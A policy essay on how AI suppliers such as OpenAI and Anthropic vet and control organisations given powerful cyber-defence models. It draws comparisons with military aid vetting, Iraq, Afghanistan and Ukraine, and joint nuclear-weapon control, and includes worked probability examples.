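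If thieves got into the accounts of one in 500 of the honest users admitted, about 18 more malicious people would have access, compared with the ten who were wrongly admitted. Rules about keys and logins may therefore prevent more misuse than identity checks. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to stop all misuse.

### What the vetting of foreign soldiers found

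The United States has been vetting foreign military units since the late 1990s. Two statutes known as the Leahy laws bar most American aid to a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. In practice, officials look for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority. Embassy staff check names against their own records, and the State Department in Washington makes further checks. A unit can become eligible again if its government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

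Leahy vetting looks at a unit's past conduct and clears the unit if officials find nothing credible against it, so a new unit, or one that operates where journalists cannot go, is likely to pass. Anthropic instead requires applicants for its higher tiers to prove that they are established and skilled. But a testing firm can have all the right certificates and still have a bad record, and Anthropic's published requirements leave background checks to the applicant.

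The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed this vetting in Egypt. Its report, *Security Assistance* (2016), found that the State Department had completed some, but not all, of the vetting of people that its policy required. The department had no specific procedures for vetting equipment, although in 2011 it had accepted a recommendation to introduce such vetting. Instead, it attested in memos that it complied with the law.

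When an AI supplier approves an organisation and lets it choose the users, the supplier may not control who ends up with access. Ammunition shipments raise the same problem because the army that receives them may later distribute them as it likes, whereas a military trainee can be identified by name and unit. Anthropic's middle tier partly addresses this by capping the number of users and limiting access to the team named in the application. Its Team plans are closer to the ammunition case because they give access to everyone in the account.

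A supplier can also vet less strictly when it values the relationship. In April 2024 the State Department said it had found five Israeli units responsible for gross violations. It accepted that Israel had dealt properly with four of them, and in August it reached the same conclusion about the fifth, so none lost its eligibility. Charles Blaha, who used to run the office responsible for the vetting, argued that the department treated Israel more leniently than other countries, but the department denied this. An AI company might feel similar pressure to be lenient with a large customer. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, but outsiders can't easily check how it treats its biggest customers.

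### Narrow or wide access

In spring 2026 the two companies disagreed about how many defenders should have these tools. The first few recipients of Anthropic's Mythos Preview included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). When Anthropic extended the programme in June, it said wider release would need safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either.

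The best argument for narrow access is that a few organisations can protect many others. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, and only Microsoft needs access to the model. Each further recipient would add less protection and give attackers another login to steal. Glasswing's results give this argument some support. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to figures that Anthropic compiled from 33 reports. But nobody knows how many more a wider group would have found.

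OpenAI, by contrast, was moving away from restricting what its models could do and towards verifying who used them, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April. The company said in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that capabilities should reach defenders broadly, with access increasing as trust grows. By September it had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces. It also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with water and power operators among the first to receive it, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

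The best argument for wide access is that attackers will soon have comparable tools whatever OpenAI does, so defenders who have to wait for access lose time. Microsoft also can't fix everything. If a utility has connected its pump controls to the internet with a default password, only the utility or someone working for it can fix that.

The choice between narrow and broad access depends on how soon attackers could get the same help elsewhere and how much of the danger lies in local systems that software makers can't reach. Narrow access makes most sense in the first months after a large jump in ability, when attackers have nothing similar and software makers have the most to repair. As other models catch up, restricting the tool gives less protection, but defenders without access still lose all the help it could give them.

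Anthropic has taken roughly this approach. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for finding and fixing flaws (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing into the expanded programme, so even independent researchers can now apply to use Mythos for defence.

OpenAI has become more cautious with its strongest models. It announced the Blue and Red tiers days after delaying a model, Astra, that had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By November, approval for Daybreak Blue no longer loosened the safeguards on Astra or several other new models. Only Red members got looser safeguards on those models, and they needed further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

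The two companies now largely agree on the structure, with strict safeguards for the public, a broad tier for defence and a small tier for attack. They have changed places in one respect, since Anthropic offers its strongest models in its lowest tier, while OpenAI does not loosen the safeguards on its strongest models at that level. This doesn't prove Anthropic is now more generous, because its filters in that tier may block more of what the models could do.

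### Supplying a state at war

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would offer Daybreak to Ukraine's government to help defend civilian infrastructure. It would work with the Ministry of Digital Transformation to give Ukrainian teams tools for finding software flaws and for developing and testing repairs. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals, energy and telecommunications. The access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, according to BBC reporting cited in *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026).

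In April, OpenAI had promised to extend its programme to governments "at every level", as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reported. The offer followed from that general policy, although a government at war is a very different operator from a water utility.

Most of the vetting described above would reveal little here, because OpenAI already knows who the applicant is and that it needs help. OpenAI does not know what the applicant will do with the tool, since Ukraine has strong reasons to attack Russian systems as well as to defend its own. A flaw found in equipment at a Ukrainian power station may also exist in a Russian one. Ukraine's cyber defenders would want to report it to the manufacturer, while its military might prefer to keep it secret and use it. OpenAI would regard an attack as outside the purpose of the offer, but many Ukrainians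 would regard it as legitimate self-defence. In delegation terms, the supplier can see the operator's type fairly well but faces a wide interest gap and hidden action.

The choice of access tier can limit damage that vetting can't. The Insider's *OpenAI бесплатно передаст Украине ИИ-систему киберзащиты Daybreak*, also drawing on the BBC, described the Ukrainian version of GPT-5.6 Sol as having looser limits than the public one. That matches Daybreak Blue, under which the model completed only 2 percent of OpenAI's advanced test requests. If Ukraine has that tier, it can get a lot of help with finding flaws and much less with turning them into attacks. Its specialists could still write the exploits themselves, so the limit makes an attack harder without ruling it out.

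Refusing would not have kept AI out of the war. Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, pointed out that Ukraine already had AI tools from OpenAI's competitors, such as Google. Hackers linked to Russia had also used Claude agents to attack Ukraine, according to Anthropic. They copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole development software for a drone maker's computer-vision system. Because the Ukrainian victims were arms suppliers, an offer limited to civilian infrastructure might not cover them, even if they wanted the model only to defend themselves.

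## Finding out whether the operator can and will use the tool

Vetting can show that a water utility is genuine and that its logins are secure, but not that it will repair the flaws it finds. Suppose a utility has had an AI model for three months, and a serious flaw the model found in the pump software is still there. Perhaps the only engineer doesn't know how to install the repair or doesn't have time. Or perhaps the engineer is ready, but the manager refuses to stop the pumps for an evening to prevent an attack that may never happen.

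An operator may leave a flaw unrepaired because its engineer has too little time or because its manager doesn't want to fix it. The supplier sees the same unrepaired flaw in either case, but lending an engineer could only help with the first problem, and a threat could only help with the second.

### Why results alone cannot tell them apart

Suppose the supplier thinks a utility is equally likely to be willing and able to repair flaws, willing but unable, or able but unwilling. A utility of the first type repairs a given flaw within three months with probability 0.8, and one of either other type does so with probability 0.2. If the flaw is still there after three months, the supplier can update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each type's starting probability by the probability that a utility of that type would not have repaired the flaw, then divides each product by the sum of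 all three.

| Type of utility | Starting probability | Chance of no repair | Probability after no repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | 1/3 | 0.2 | 1/9 |
| Willing but unable | 1/3 | 0.8 | 4/9 |
| Able but unwilling | 1/3 | 0.8 | 4/9 |

The supplier now knows that something is probably wrong, but more results like these won't show whether the utility is unable or unwilling to repair flaws. After a second unrepaired flaw, the chance that the utility is willing and able falls to 3 percent, while inability and unwillingness stay tied at about 48 percent each. They stay tied only because the supplier started out thinking them equally likely. If it had started out thinking unwillingness twice as likely as inability, it would still think so after a hundred failures.

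### Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine

Between 2003 and 2011 the United States spent more than $25 billion on Iraq's security forces and assigned tens of thousands of people to train and advise them. In June 2014 those forces collapsed at Mosul when Islamic State attacked with far fewer fighters than they had on paper. Biddle argues that Iraq's leaders never wanted the army Washington was trying to build, a problem that better training would not have fixed.

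The Americans wanted a skilled Iraqi army that would protect every sect and fight both Sunni insurgents and Shiite militias. Prime ministers Ibrahim al-Jaafari and Nouri al-Maliki were in a power struggle, mostly among Shiite factions, that the army might decide. They could not count on the loyalty of professional officers trained by Americans, and probably saw them as a tool of American influence, so they promoted loyalists. Officers therefore had good reason to learn only the skills of a loyal militia. As American troops left, Maliki replaced the few apolitical officers the Americans had managed to install, and realistic training became rarer.

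By 2014 the Iraqi army was unable to fight a serious battle, but Biddle attributes this to its government's unwillingness. More training would not have helped much. A supplier also has to ask who is unwilling. When Ramadi fell in 2015, US defence secretary Ash Carter said Iraqi troops had shown no will to fight although they vastly outnumbered the enemy. Carter was talking about the soldiers, whereas Biddle's explanation is about their rulers. Similarly, an engineer at a water utility may be willing to use a tool when the manager is not, or the reverse.

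Willingness can also change. Biddle's example is South Korea, whose army made little use of the American aid it received before the North invaded in June 1950. The invasion threatened President Syngman Rhee more than any rival at home did, so he now needed a competent army. By January 1953 South Korean units held 59 percent of the front line. The United States had also taken command of the army and sent almost 3,000 advisers, so Rhee's change of priorities can't explain all of the improvement.

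The Afghan forces that the United States funded failed in both ability and will. The United States allocated nearly $90 billion to them over two decades, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. In 2021 Congress heard that the Afghan government would last at least six months to a year after American troops left. Kabul fell in less than two weeks, according to the Washington Examiner's *After embarrassing miscues, US seeks better ways to predict will to fight*.

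SIGAR found that Afghan soldiers had depended on American airstrikes (7,423 in 2019) and on American contractors to maintain their aircraft. They also counted on the United States to make their government pay them. After the United States agreed in 2020 to withdraw, it cut back the airstrikes and later removed the contractors. Units ran short of ammunition, food and water, and morale collapsed. Even a soldier who wanted to defend the country might see no point in holding a post that nobody would resupply.

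The Americans were unlikely to see this in their ratings. They mostly counted inputs and outputs, such as equipment and trained soldiers, and they changed their rating methods five times during the troop surge. The highest rating they recorded while handing over security was "independent with advisors", although the aim was an army that needed no advisers. American troops often led missions or filled gaps, so a successful mission showed only what the two armies could do together.

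SIGAR's explanation relies heavily on interviews. The Defense and State Departments denied SIGAR access to their staff, and the Defense Department disputed some of its conclusions. The former Afghan officials SIGAR interviewed had an obvious reason to blame the American withdrawal. But the Afghan forces' dependence on American aircraft, contractors and supplies is well documented, and it would have weakened even a determined army.

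Six months later, American forecasts were wrong in the other direction. Congress heard in February 2022 that Kyiv would fall within three or four days of a Russian invasion. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, later explained one source of the mistake. He had thought the Ukrainians were less ready than they should have been. "Therefore, I questioned their will to fight," he said. He had some reason to infer this, since a country that means to fight usually prepares. But *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) reports that Ukraine's leaders played down the danger partly to prevent panic and protect the economy.

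There was also direct evidence that Ukrainians were willing to fight. American agencies had seen private polling that suggested strong support for resistance, and residents of Kharkiv were training for guerrilla war. Berrier said in May 2022 that the agencies as a whole had never concluded that Ukrainians lacked the will to fight. The agencies had also overestimated Russia, which failed to control the air or secure its battlefield communications. So Kyiv's survival does not show how much of their error was about Ukrainian will and how much was about Russian ability.

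Senator Angus King said the United States could have done more for Ukraine earlier if its forecast had been better. A supplier that waits for proof of an operator's will before helping can miss the period when help is most useful.

### Assessing will separately

RAND, an American research organisation, had already proposed a way to study will in its own right. The US Army commissioned the work to help it judge the will of partner nations, according to Hodges, Connable and colleagues. One of the resulting reports, *Will to Fight* by Connable, McNerney and colleagues (2018), covers military units and advises the army to adopt a single definition of will and to include will in war games and in every overall estimate of fighting strength.

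Its companion, *National Will to Fight* by McNerney, Connable and colleagues, covers what RAND defines as a government's determination to carry on sustained military and other operations. The report's model has 15 variables, which analysts can adapt to a particular conflict. The researchers accept that the numbers of weapons and troops matter, but think political and economic conditions often decide whether a government keeps fighting.

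Separating the two levels helps in a case like Iraq, where an analyst would ask at unit level whether a battalion at Mosul would hold its ground, and at national level whether Maliki wanted a battalion that could. A critic in the defence magazine War on the Rocks objected that RAND's unit-level work concentrated on the battlefield and missed political will, which the critic considered more important. Biddle finds Iraq's trouble at the national level.

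RAND calls the national model exploratory. Its main use is to get analysts to look for evidence of will instead of inferring it from equipment. In Ukraine, they would have given more weight to the polling and to eight years of war in the Donbas region. The model might still not have produced the right forecast.

After their errors over Afghanistan and Ukraine, US intelligence agencies began a review that used both countries as case studies. In May 2022 Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said it would examine how they assess "will to fight" and "capacity to fight", and that they were looking at different methods for each. Separating the two was sensible, but it didn't quickly lead to better methods. James Clapper, a former director who had talked with the working group, said that year that the group was having little success. He advised agencies to attach heavy caveats to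 such forecasts, because in his experience they had never reliably predicted the will to fight.

### Glasswing's unrepaired flaws

An AI supplier can see more than an intelligence agency can, because it knows which flaws its model found and can often check whether anyone repaired them. In the open-source part of Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic looks for the flaws and the projects' maintainers write most of the repairs.

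In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck harshly reviewed the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). According to the company, only 217 of the 37,966 findings that Anthropic reported were marked as fixed, which is less than 0.6 percent. If maintainers had received all 37,966 and ignored the rest, this would be non-use on a very large scale.

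Most of those findings never reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the total counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The table compares Anthropic's November figures with the May figures in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
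|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

The number of reports includes some that Anthropic sent without outside review, often because maintainers had asked for everything at once. By November, maintainers had patched at least 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, up from 6 percent in May. Only about 13 percent of the suspected flaws had been reported. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". If a supplier judged maintainers by the share of all suspected flaws they had patched, it would be blaming them for its own shortage of reviewers.

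The count of 217 fixes is also probably too low. VulnCheck took it from Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report, but Anthropic's dashboard listed 629. Patrick Garrity, who made VulnCheck's count, had noticed a similar gap in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity, 2026). Timing may explain part of the gap, because Anthropic withholds most details of a finding until its disclosure window closes. VulnCheck found it damning that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but the dashboard gained 208 over the same period.

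VulnCheck also treated a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delayed. But Anthropic calls a finding a "duplicate" when it is the same bug as another of its own findings, so the jump suggests that Anthropic had been counting some bugs more than once. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and benefits from attention to the subject, while Anthropic benefits if its programme looks successful. Outsiders can't settle every dispute, because Anthropic keeps many details secret so that attackers can't use them. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026) called that secrecy a big problem and the low number of patches "weird".

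In May, Anthropic gave two reasons why maintainers' progress on repairs might be better than it looked. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some also repair flaws without publishing a notice, so Anthropic may miss those repairs.

The point about the 90 days was a good one in May but is much weaker now. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May, so the 90 days had ended for all of them by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those early reports, they would cover only 39 percent. The real share could be higher if Anthropic has missed many repairs or has since removed many of the early reports as duplicates. Otherwise, maintainers left most of the early reports unrepaired for at least five months.

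Anthropic's third reason was that maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down, were already overloaded with poor AI-written bug reports. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91 percent in May to 71 percent in November. The drop is consistent with volunteers being overloaded, although some of the later reports may have been too recent for a reply.

Mozilla did much better. It found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview. By 22 May, the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had together patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Mozilla was working on its own code with its own staff, so it didn't have to wait for an outside company to check and send each finding. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security product also repair their own code, and they patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

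This contrast suggests that the volunteers mostly lacked time and staff, not will. But Mozilla had chosen to take part and was presumably keener than average, so the contrast doesn't prove this. The figure of 271 includes only flaws that Mozilla fixed, so it doesn't give a success rate.

An operator may also hold back because the tool isn't worth the trouble. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, joined Anthropic's scanning service in late October 2026 and received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities a few days later. They confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se), by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. The fix suggested in one report would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

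The curl team worked hard on the reports and had dealt with 30 of the 41 genuine problems by the time Stenberg wrote. The maintainers were clearly willing and able, but Stenberg said it was reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. If curl leaves the service, Anthropic would be wrong to conclude that curl's maintainers don't care about security. A supplier should check the quality of what it sent before it judges the operator.

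### Supplying the missing capacity

In the example of the three types, inability and unwillingness were equally likely, at 4/9 each, after one unrepaired flaw. The supplier can help distinguish them by giving the utility what it seems to lack. Suppose lending an engineer for the next flaw raises the willing but unable utility's chance of repairing it from 0.2 to 0.8. The able but unwilling utility's chance stays at 0.2, because it already had enough staff.

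| Type of utility | Before the help | If there is still no repair | If there is a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | 11% | 5% | 17% |
| Willing but unable | 44% | 19% | 67% |
| Able but unwilling | 44% | 76% | 17% |

The 76 percent comes from multiplying each type's probability by its new chance of leaving the flaw unfixed. That gives 1/9 × 0.2 = 0.022 for the willing and able utility, 4/9 × 0.2 = 0.089 for the willing but unable one, and 4/9 × 0.8 = 0.356 for the able but unwilling one. The total is 0.467, and 0.356 is about 76 percent of it. Without the engineer, the last two types would still have been equally likely after the same second failure.

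The supplier should therefore ask what the operator lacks, provide it for a limited time, and check again whether the operator makes repairs. If it does, the supplier can keep helping or find someone else who will. If it doesn't, the supplier has reason to suspect that the operator is unwilling, and to consider attaching conditions to further supply. With a 76 percent probability of unwillingness, the supplier would still misjudge about one utility in four, so it might want to test once more. A third failure, with the engineer still there, would raise the probability to about 93 percent.

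*Schrödinger's Security Partner*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, recommends something similar for military advisers. Its example is an army whose patrols suffer because its vehicles keep breaking down. Advisers could spend 18 months mentoring the battalion responsible for maintenance and spare parts, then check whether more vehicles are working. If not, they should look for corruption in the supply chain, political interference or bad incentives.

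The test works only if the help is good enough. If the borrowed engineer doesn't know the plant's old controllers and raises a willing but unable utility's chance of success only to 0.5, the probability that the utility is unwilling after another failure is 59 percent instead of 76. A supplier that overestimates its help will blame operators for being unwilling when they still can't do the work.

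Too much help also keeps the supplier from learning whether the utility is willing to fix its flaws. If the borrowed engineer makes every repair without needing anything from the utility, the flaws get fixed even when the utility is unwilling. The Americans had this problem in Afghanistan when they led missions themselves. It would be better for the engineer to prepare and test the repair, and for the utility's manager to decide when to stop the pumps.

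A supplier could also send an engineer to every utility from the start. One failure would then put the probability that the utility is unwilling at 67 percent, so the supplier would detect unwillingness sooner. But some engineers would go to utilities that could have managed alone, and a successful repair wouldn't show whether the utility had needed help. Sending engineers from the start makes sense when leaving a flaw open for another three months is very dangerous.

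Open-source maintainers are short of people who can finish a repair. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* by Higgins, Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, said that helping a project means writing the fix, testing it and then working with the existing maintainers to get it accepted. He said the last step is tricky because open source depends on trust. A stranger with money and a good model may therefore add less capacity than it seems.

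In August 2026 Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. The number of known patches rose from 421 in September to 629 in November. The fund may have contributed to this rise, but maintainers were also receiving more reports. A better test would be to give extra help to some overloaded projects before others and compare how many flaws each group repaired.

### Drills, staged delivery and matching contributions

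A drill can test ability much as help tests willingness. The supplier could put a harmless flaw in a copy of the plant's software, tell the utility that it is watching, and see whether the utility repairs the flaw. Being watched gives an unwilling utility a reason to try, so suppose its chance of success rises to 0.8 while an unable utility's stays at 0.2. From the tie at 4/9 each, a failed drill raises the probability of inability to 76 percent. A successful drill raises the probability of unwillingness to 67 percent, because the utility has shown that it can make repairs but has left a real flaw alone. If it then leaves another real flaw unrepaired even with a borrowed engineer, the probability of unwillingness rises to 89 percent.

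But operators can rehearse for drills. Many advisers interviewed for the Irregular Warfare Initiative article admitted teaching partner forces to the test, partly to make their own instruction look effective. A utility that can't use the tool might likewise pass by hiring a contractor for the day. Surprise drills are harder to prepare for, but an unwilling utility that doesn't know about the test has no extra reason to try. A failure would then again fit inability and unwillingness equally well.

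Staged delivery means supplying a little at first and more once the operator has used it. A utility might receive five of the flaws the model found, then five more once it has repaired the first five or explained why it can't. This suits overloaded operators and shortens the list of unrepaired flaws that a thief could steal. But attackers might find the withheld flaws in the meantime, so the supplier should send the most dangerous ones first.

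Success at a small scale doesn't always carry over to a larger one. Biddle notes that governments in South Vietnam and the Philippines were more willing to accept professional special forces than a professional regular army, because small units threatened them less. In the Sahel, the United States trained elite units that became skilled at raids while the armies around them decayed, and some of the officers it had helped later seized power. Similarly, a utility might quickly repair flaws in its billing system but refuse to make changes to its pumps. The early stages should therefore include at least one repair of the kind the supplier cares about most.

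The supplier can also ask the operator to contribute something. Suppose a utility that would use the model values it at $10,000, and one that mainly wants to tell its regulator it has the model values it at $2,000. If the supplier asks for $5,000, only the first should accept. But if the first has only $1,000 to spare, it will also refuse, and the supplier will wrongly conclude that it is unwilling to use the model. The supplier should therefore ask for something a poor operator can give, such as a written promise from the manager to stop the pumps for one evening a month.

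Biddle also points out that a government can use military aid to replace money it would have spent on its army anyway, then use that money to reward political allies. A utility could likewise count a salary it already pays as its contribution and add nothing. The supplier should therefore compare the operator's total effort before and after it received the tool.

An operator's conduct before it had anything to gain from the supplier is harder to fake. In December 2021 Brad Wenstrup, a member of the US House Intelligence Committee, attended a military ceremony in Ukraine where participants read out the names of soldiers who had died in the Donbas the day before. Merchant and Lee report that Wenstrup took this as a sign that Ukrainians had the will to fight, two months before Congress heard that Kyiv would fall in days.

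## Dividing the decisions between supplier and operator

Suppose a water utility has shown that it can and will repair its flaws, and now wants an AI model to attack its live pump controls to find out whether a suspected flaw is real. Someone has to decide whether the model should be available for such work at all, which of its filters to loosen, and whether to cut the test network off from the internet. Someone also has to pick the night, name the machines the model may attack, and stop the test if it goes wrong. If the supplier and the utility don't settle these decisions in advance, each may assume that the other has made them.

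The table gives a sensible default for each decision.

| Decision | Who is best placed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the capability | Supplier | It has tested the model and can see the combined risk from all its operators. |
| Setting the safeguards | Supplier, at the operator's request | The operator knows which filters get in its way, but loosening them also puts outsiders at risk. |
| Isolating the environment | Operator, with a check by the supplier | Only the operator controls its network, but the supplier may be relying on the isolation when it loosens the safeguards. |
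| Authorising each use | Operator for routine work, both for uses that could seriously harm outsiders | The operator knows its plant but has less reason to worry about damage elsewhere. |
| Choosing the target | Operator, within limits both have agreed | It knows which systems it owns and which can safely fail. |
| Updating | Supplier writes the update, operator chooses when to install it | The supplier knows what needs fixing, and the operator knows when an interruption would do least harm. |
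| Shutting down | Either | An unnecessary stop usually costs far less than a missed one. |
| Reporting incidents | Whoever notices first tells the other and anyone harmed | Either may hold the only evidence. |

Where the model runs can override these defaults. A supplier that hosts the model can update it without asking the operator, whereas an operator with a copy in a closed network can refuse updates indefinitely. Shutting down here means stopping the model, and only the utility should decide whether to stop the pumps.

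### Sole control, joint control and vetoes

Under sole control, one party decides. Under joint control, both must consent. Under a supplier veto, the operator can go ahead unless the supplier objects in time.

Suppose each party approves 1% of the uses it should refuse and refuses 10% of the uses it should approve, and that their errors are independent. If both must consent, a wrongful use goes ahead only when both mistakenly approve it, which happens in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases. But a justified use is blocked when either party refuses, which happens in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of cases. If either may act alone, wrongful uses go ahead in 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of cases, and justified uses are blocked in 10% × 10% = 1% of cases.

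Errors are rarely independent, because the supplier often learns about a case from the operator. Suppose that in half of cases both parties rely on the same report and make the same decision, and in the other half they judge independently. The rate of wrongful use under joint control is then half of 1% plus half of 0.01%, or 0.505%, which is about 50 times the rate if all errors were independent.

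| Rule | Wrongful use, independent errors | Failure, independent errors | Wrongful use, half of decisions shared | Failure, half of decisions shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party decides | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Both must consent | 0.01% | 19% | 0.505% | 14.5% |
| Either may act | 1.99% | 1% | 1.495% | 5.5% |

The best rule depends on how much harm each mistake does. If the parties' errors are independent, requiring a second consent prevents 0.99 percentage points of wrongful use but adds 9 points of missed justified use. If half of all proposed uses are justified, joint control is better than sole control when a wrongful use does more than about nine times as much harm as a missed one. Below that threshold, letting either party act alone is better. Sharing only half the decisions does not change the threshold, but it halves the second party's effect. Sole control makes sense when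 the second party would mostly repeat the first one's judgement, takes too long, or is much less accurate.

An exploit that works on many towns' pumps could easily pass the threshold, so the supplier and the operator should both have to approve its use. But either one should be able to stop a test that is under way, because an unnecessary stop wastes an evening, while failing to stop a dangerous test could let the model break into somebody else's network.

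When the supplier doesn't answer a request in time, the request fails under joint control but goes ahead under a veto if the operator wants it. Suppose the supplier answers only half of all requests in time, and errors are independent. Under joint control, justified uses fail in 59.5% of cases (half of 19% plus half of 100%). Under a veto, they fail in only 14.5%, but wrongful use rises from 0.005% to 0.505%. A supplier that wants joint control over urgent work therefore has to pay for people who can answer at night.

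### Two keys for one missile

Britain and the United States built joint control into the hardware of a nuclear missile. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in Britain. According to Twigge and Scott's *The Other Other Missiles of October* (2000), British crews operated the missiles and American officers kept custody of the warheads. Each country sent orders through its own chain of command. A British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its order.

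The agreement required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch. *A matter of joint decision* (Jones, 2024) describes a second agreement, the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958, on how the governments would consult each other before using American nuclear forces based in Britain or British forces with American warheads. The keys could block a launch, but the prime minister and president still needed a way to reach a decision within a few minutes.

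The keys were also less secure than they looked. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway, and the manufacturer and the US Air Force had to correct the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the two keys was "a game we all played". The supplier's veto was probably weaker than the operator's, although the two were formally equal. Twigge and Scott think British crews could perhaps have armed their missiles without American consent, but they consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have launched without the British, because only one American took part in each launch.

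The second key added little delay. The two countries first planned a slower safeguard, storing the warheads separately from the missiles. Preparing a missile would then have taken 24 hours if the warheads were at the main missile bases and 57 hours if they were at Lakenheath, another base. With the warhead fitted, it took 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the allies decided to fit the warheads permanently. The US secretary of state was warned that one of the keys would then be the Americans' only real control.

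Joint control covered the launch but not every earlier decision. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross had 59 of the 60 missiles made ready to start a 15-minute countdown, apparently without consulting the Americans. He had the authority to do this, and he assumed that American officers in Britain would notice and report it. But a higher state of alert could have alarmed the Soviet Union during negotiations. Britain had no veto over an American attack on Cuba, which might have started the war in which the missiles would be used. British military chiefs expected that Washington might inform them of such an attack without consulting them.

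A water utility could similarly have an exploit written, tested and ready on a laptop before asking for consent to run it. If the supplier wants a say in the dangerous step, the supplier and operator have to agree on which step that is.

### Coded locks

Other NATO allies also had aircraft and missiles that could carry American nuclear weapons. After a critical report from the congressional committee on atomic energy, President Kennedy stopped sending these allies more weapons. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, says the halt lasted until there were plans to fit the weapons with permissive action links. These locks stop anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials wanted them to guard against "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

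The second danger applied to the supplier's own soldiers too. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) records Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The earliest were simple locks on the firing system. Later versions encrypted information that the warhead needed to detonate, and some weapons could destroy themselves without a nuclear explosion if someone tampered with them.

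The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. In the worked example, their concern corresponds to the 19 percent. According to a history republished by OpEdNews, an official named Pender pointed out that a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, though it would probably remove the main reason for doing so. That is a considerable benefit, provided the ally cannot eventually defeat the lock.

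NATO still shares nuclear weapons on this principle. American forces keep custody of bombs stored in several European countries, and some allies supply aircraft and crews to deliver them. An allied crew can deliver a bomb only if the United States releases it and the ally agrees to fly the mission. Under NATO's procedure, the Nuclear Planning Group must also give political approval.

An AI supplier could put a comparable lock on a model inside an operator's closed network, for example by making the model stop working unless the operator entered a new code each week. Unlike a bomb's code, which permits one explosion, each weekly code would permit thousands of requests. The lock would limit how long the operator could use the model without the supplier's consent, but not what the operator did with it during that week. A supplier that wanted joint control over each attack would need to require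 a separate code for each one and have some way of knowing what the operator intended to do with that code.

### American consent to Ukrainian strikes

A supplier can also have a say over each use without fitting a lock. The United States gave Ukraine ATACMS, ballistic missiles that can reach targets up to about 190 miles away, but for months refused to let it fire them into Russia. President Biden relaxed the ban in November 2024. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had since introduced an unannounced review that gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the final say on such strikes. Officials told the newspaper that Ukraine had fired no ATACMS into Russia since late spring because of the review, and that the United States had refused at least one request.

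Ukraine already had the missiles, so it presumably complied because it needed American intelligence and further supplies. The review reportedly also covered Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that Britain had supplied, because Ukraine relied on American targeting data to use it. A country that supplies one essential input can therefore gain a veto over a tool that another country provided.

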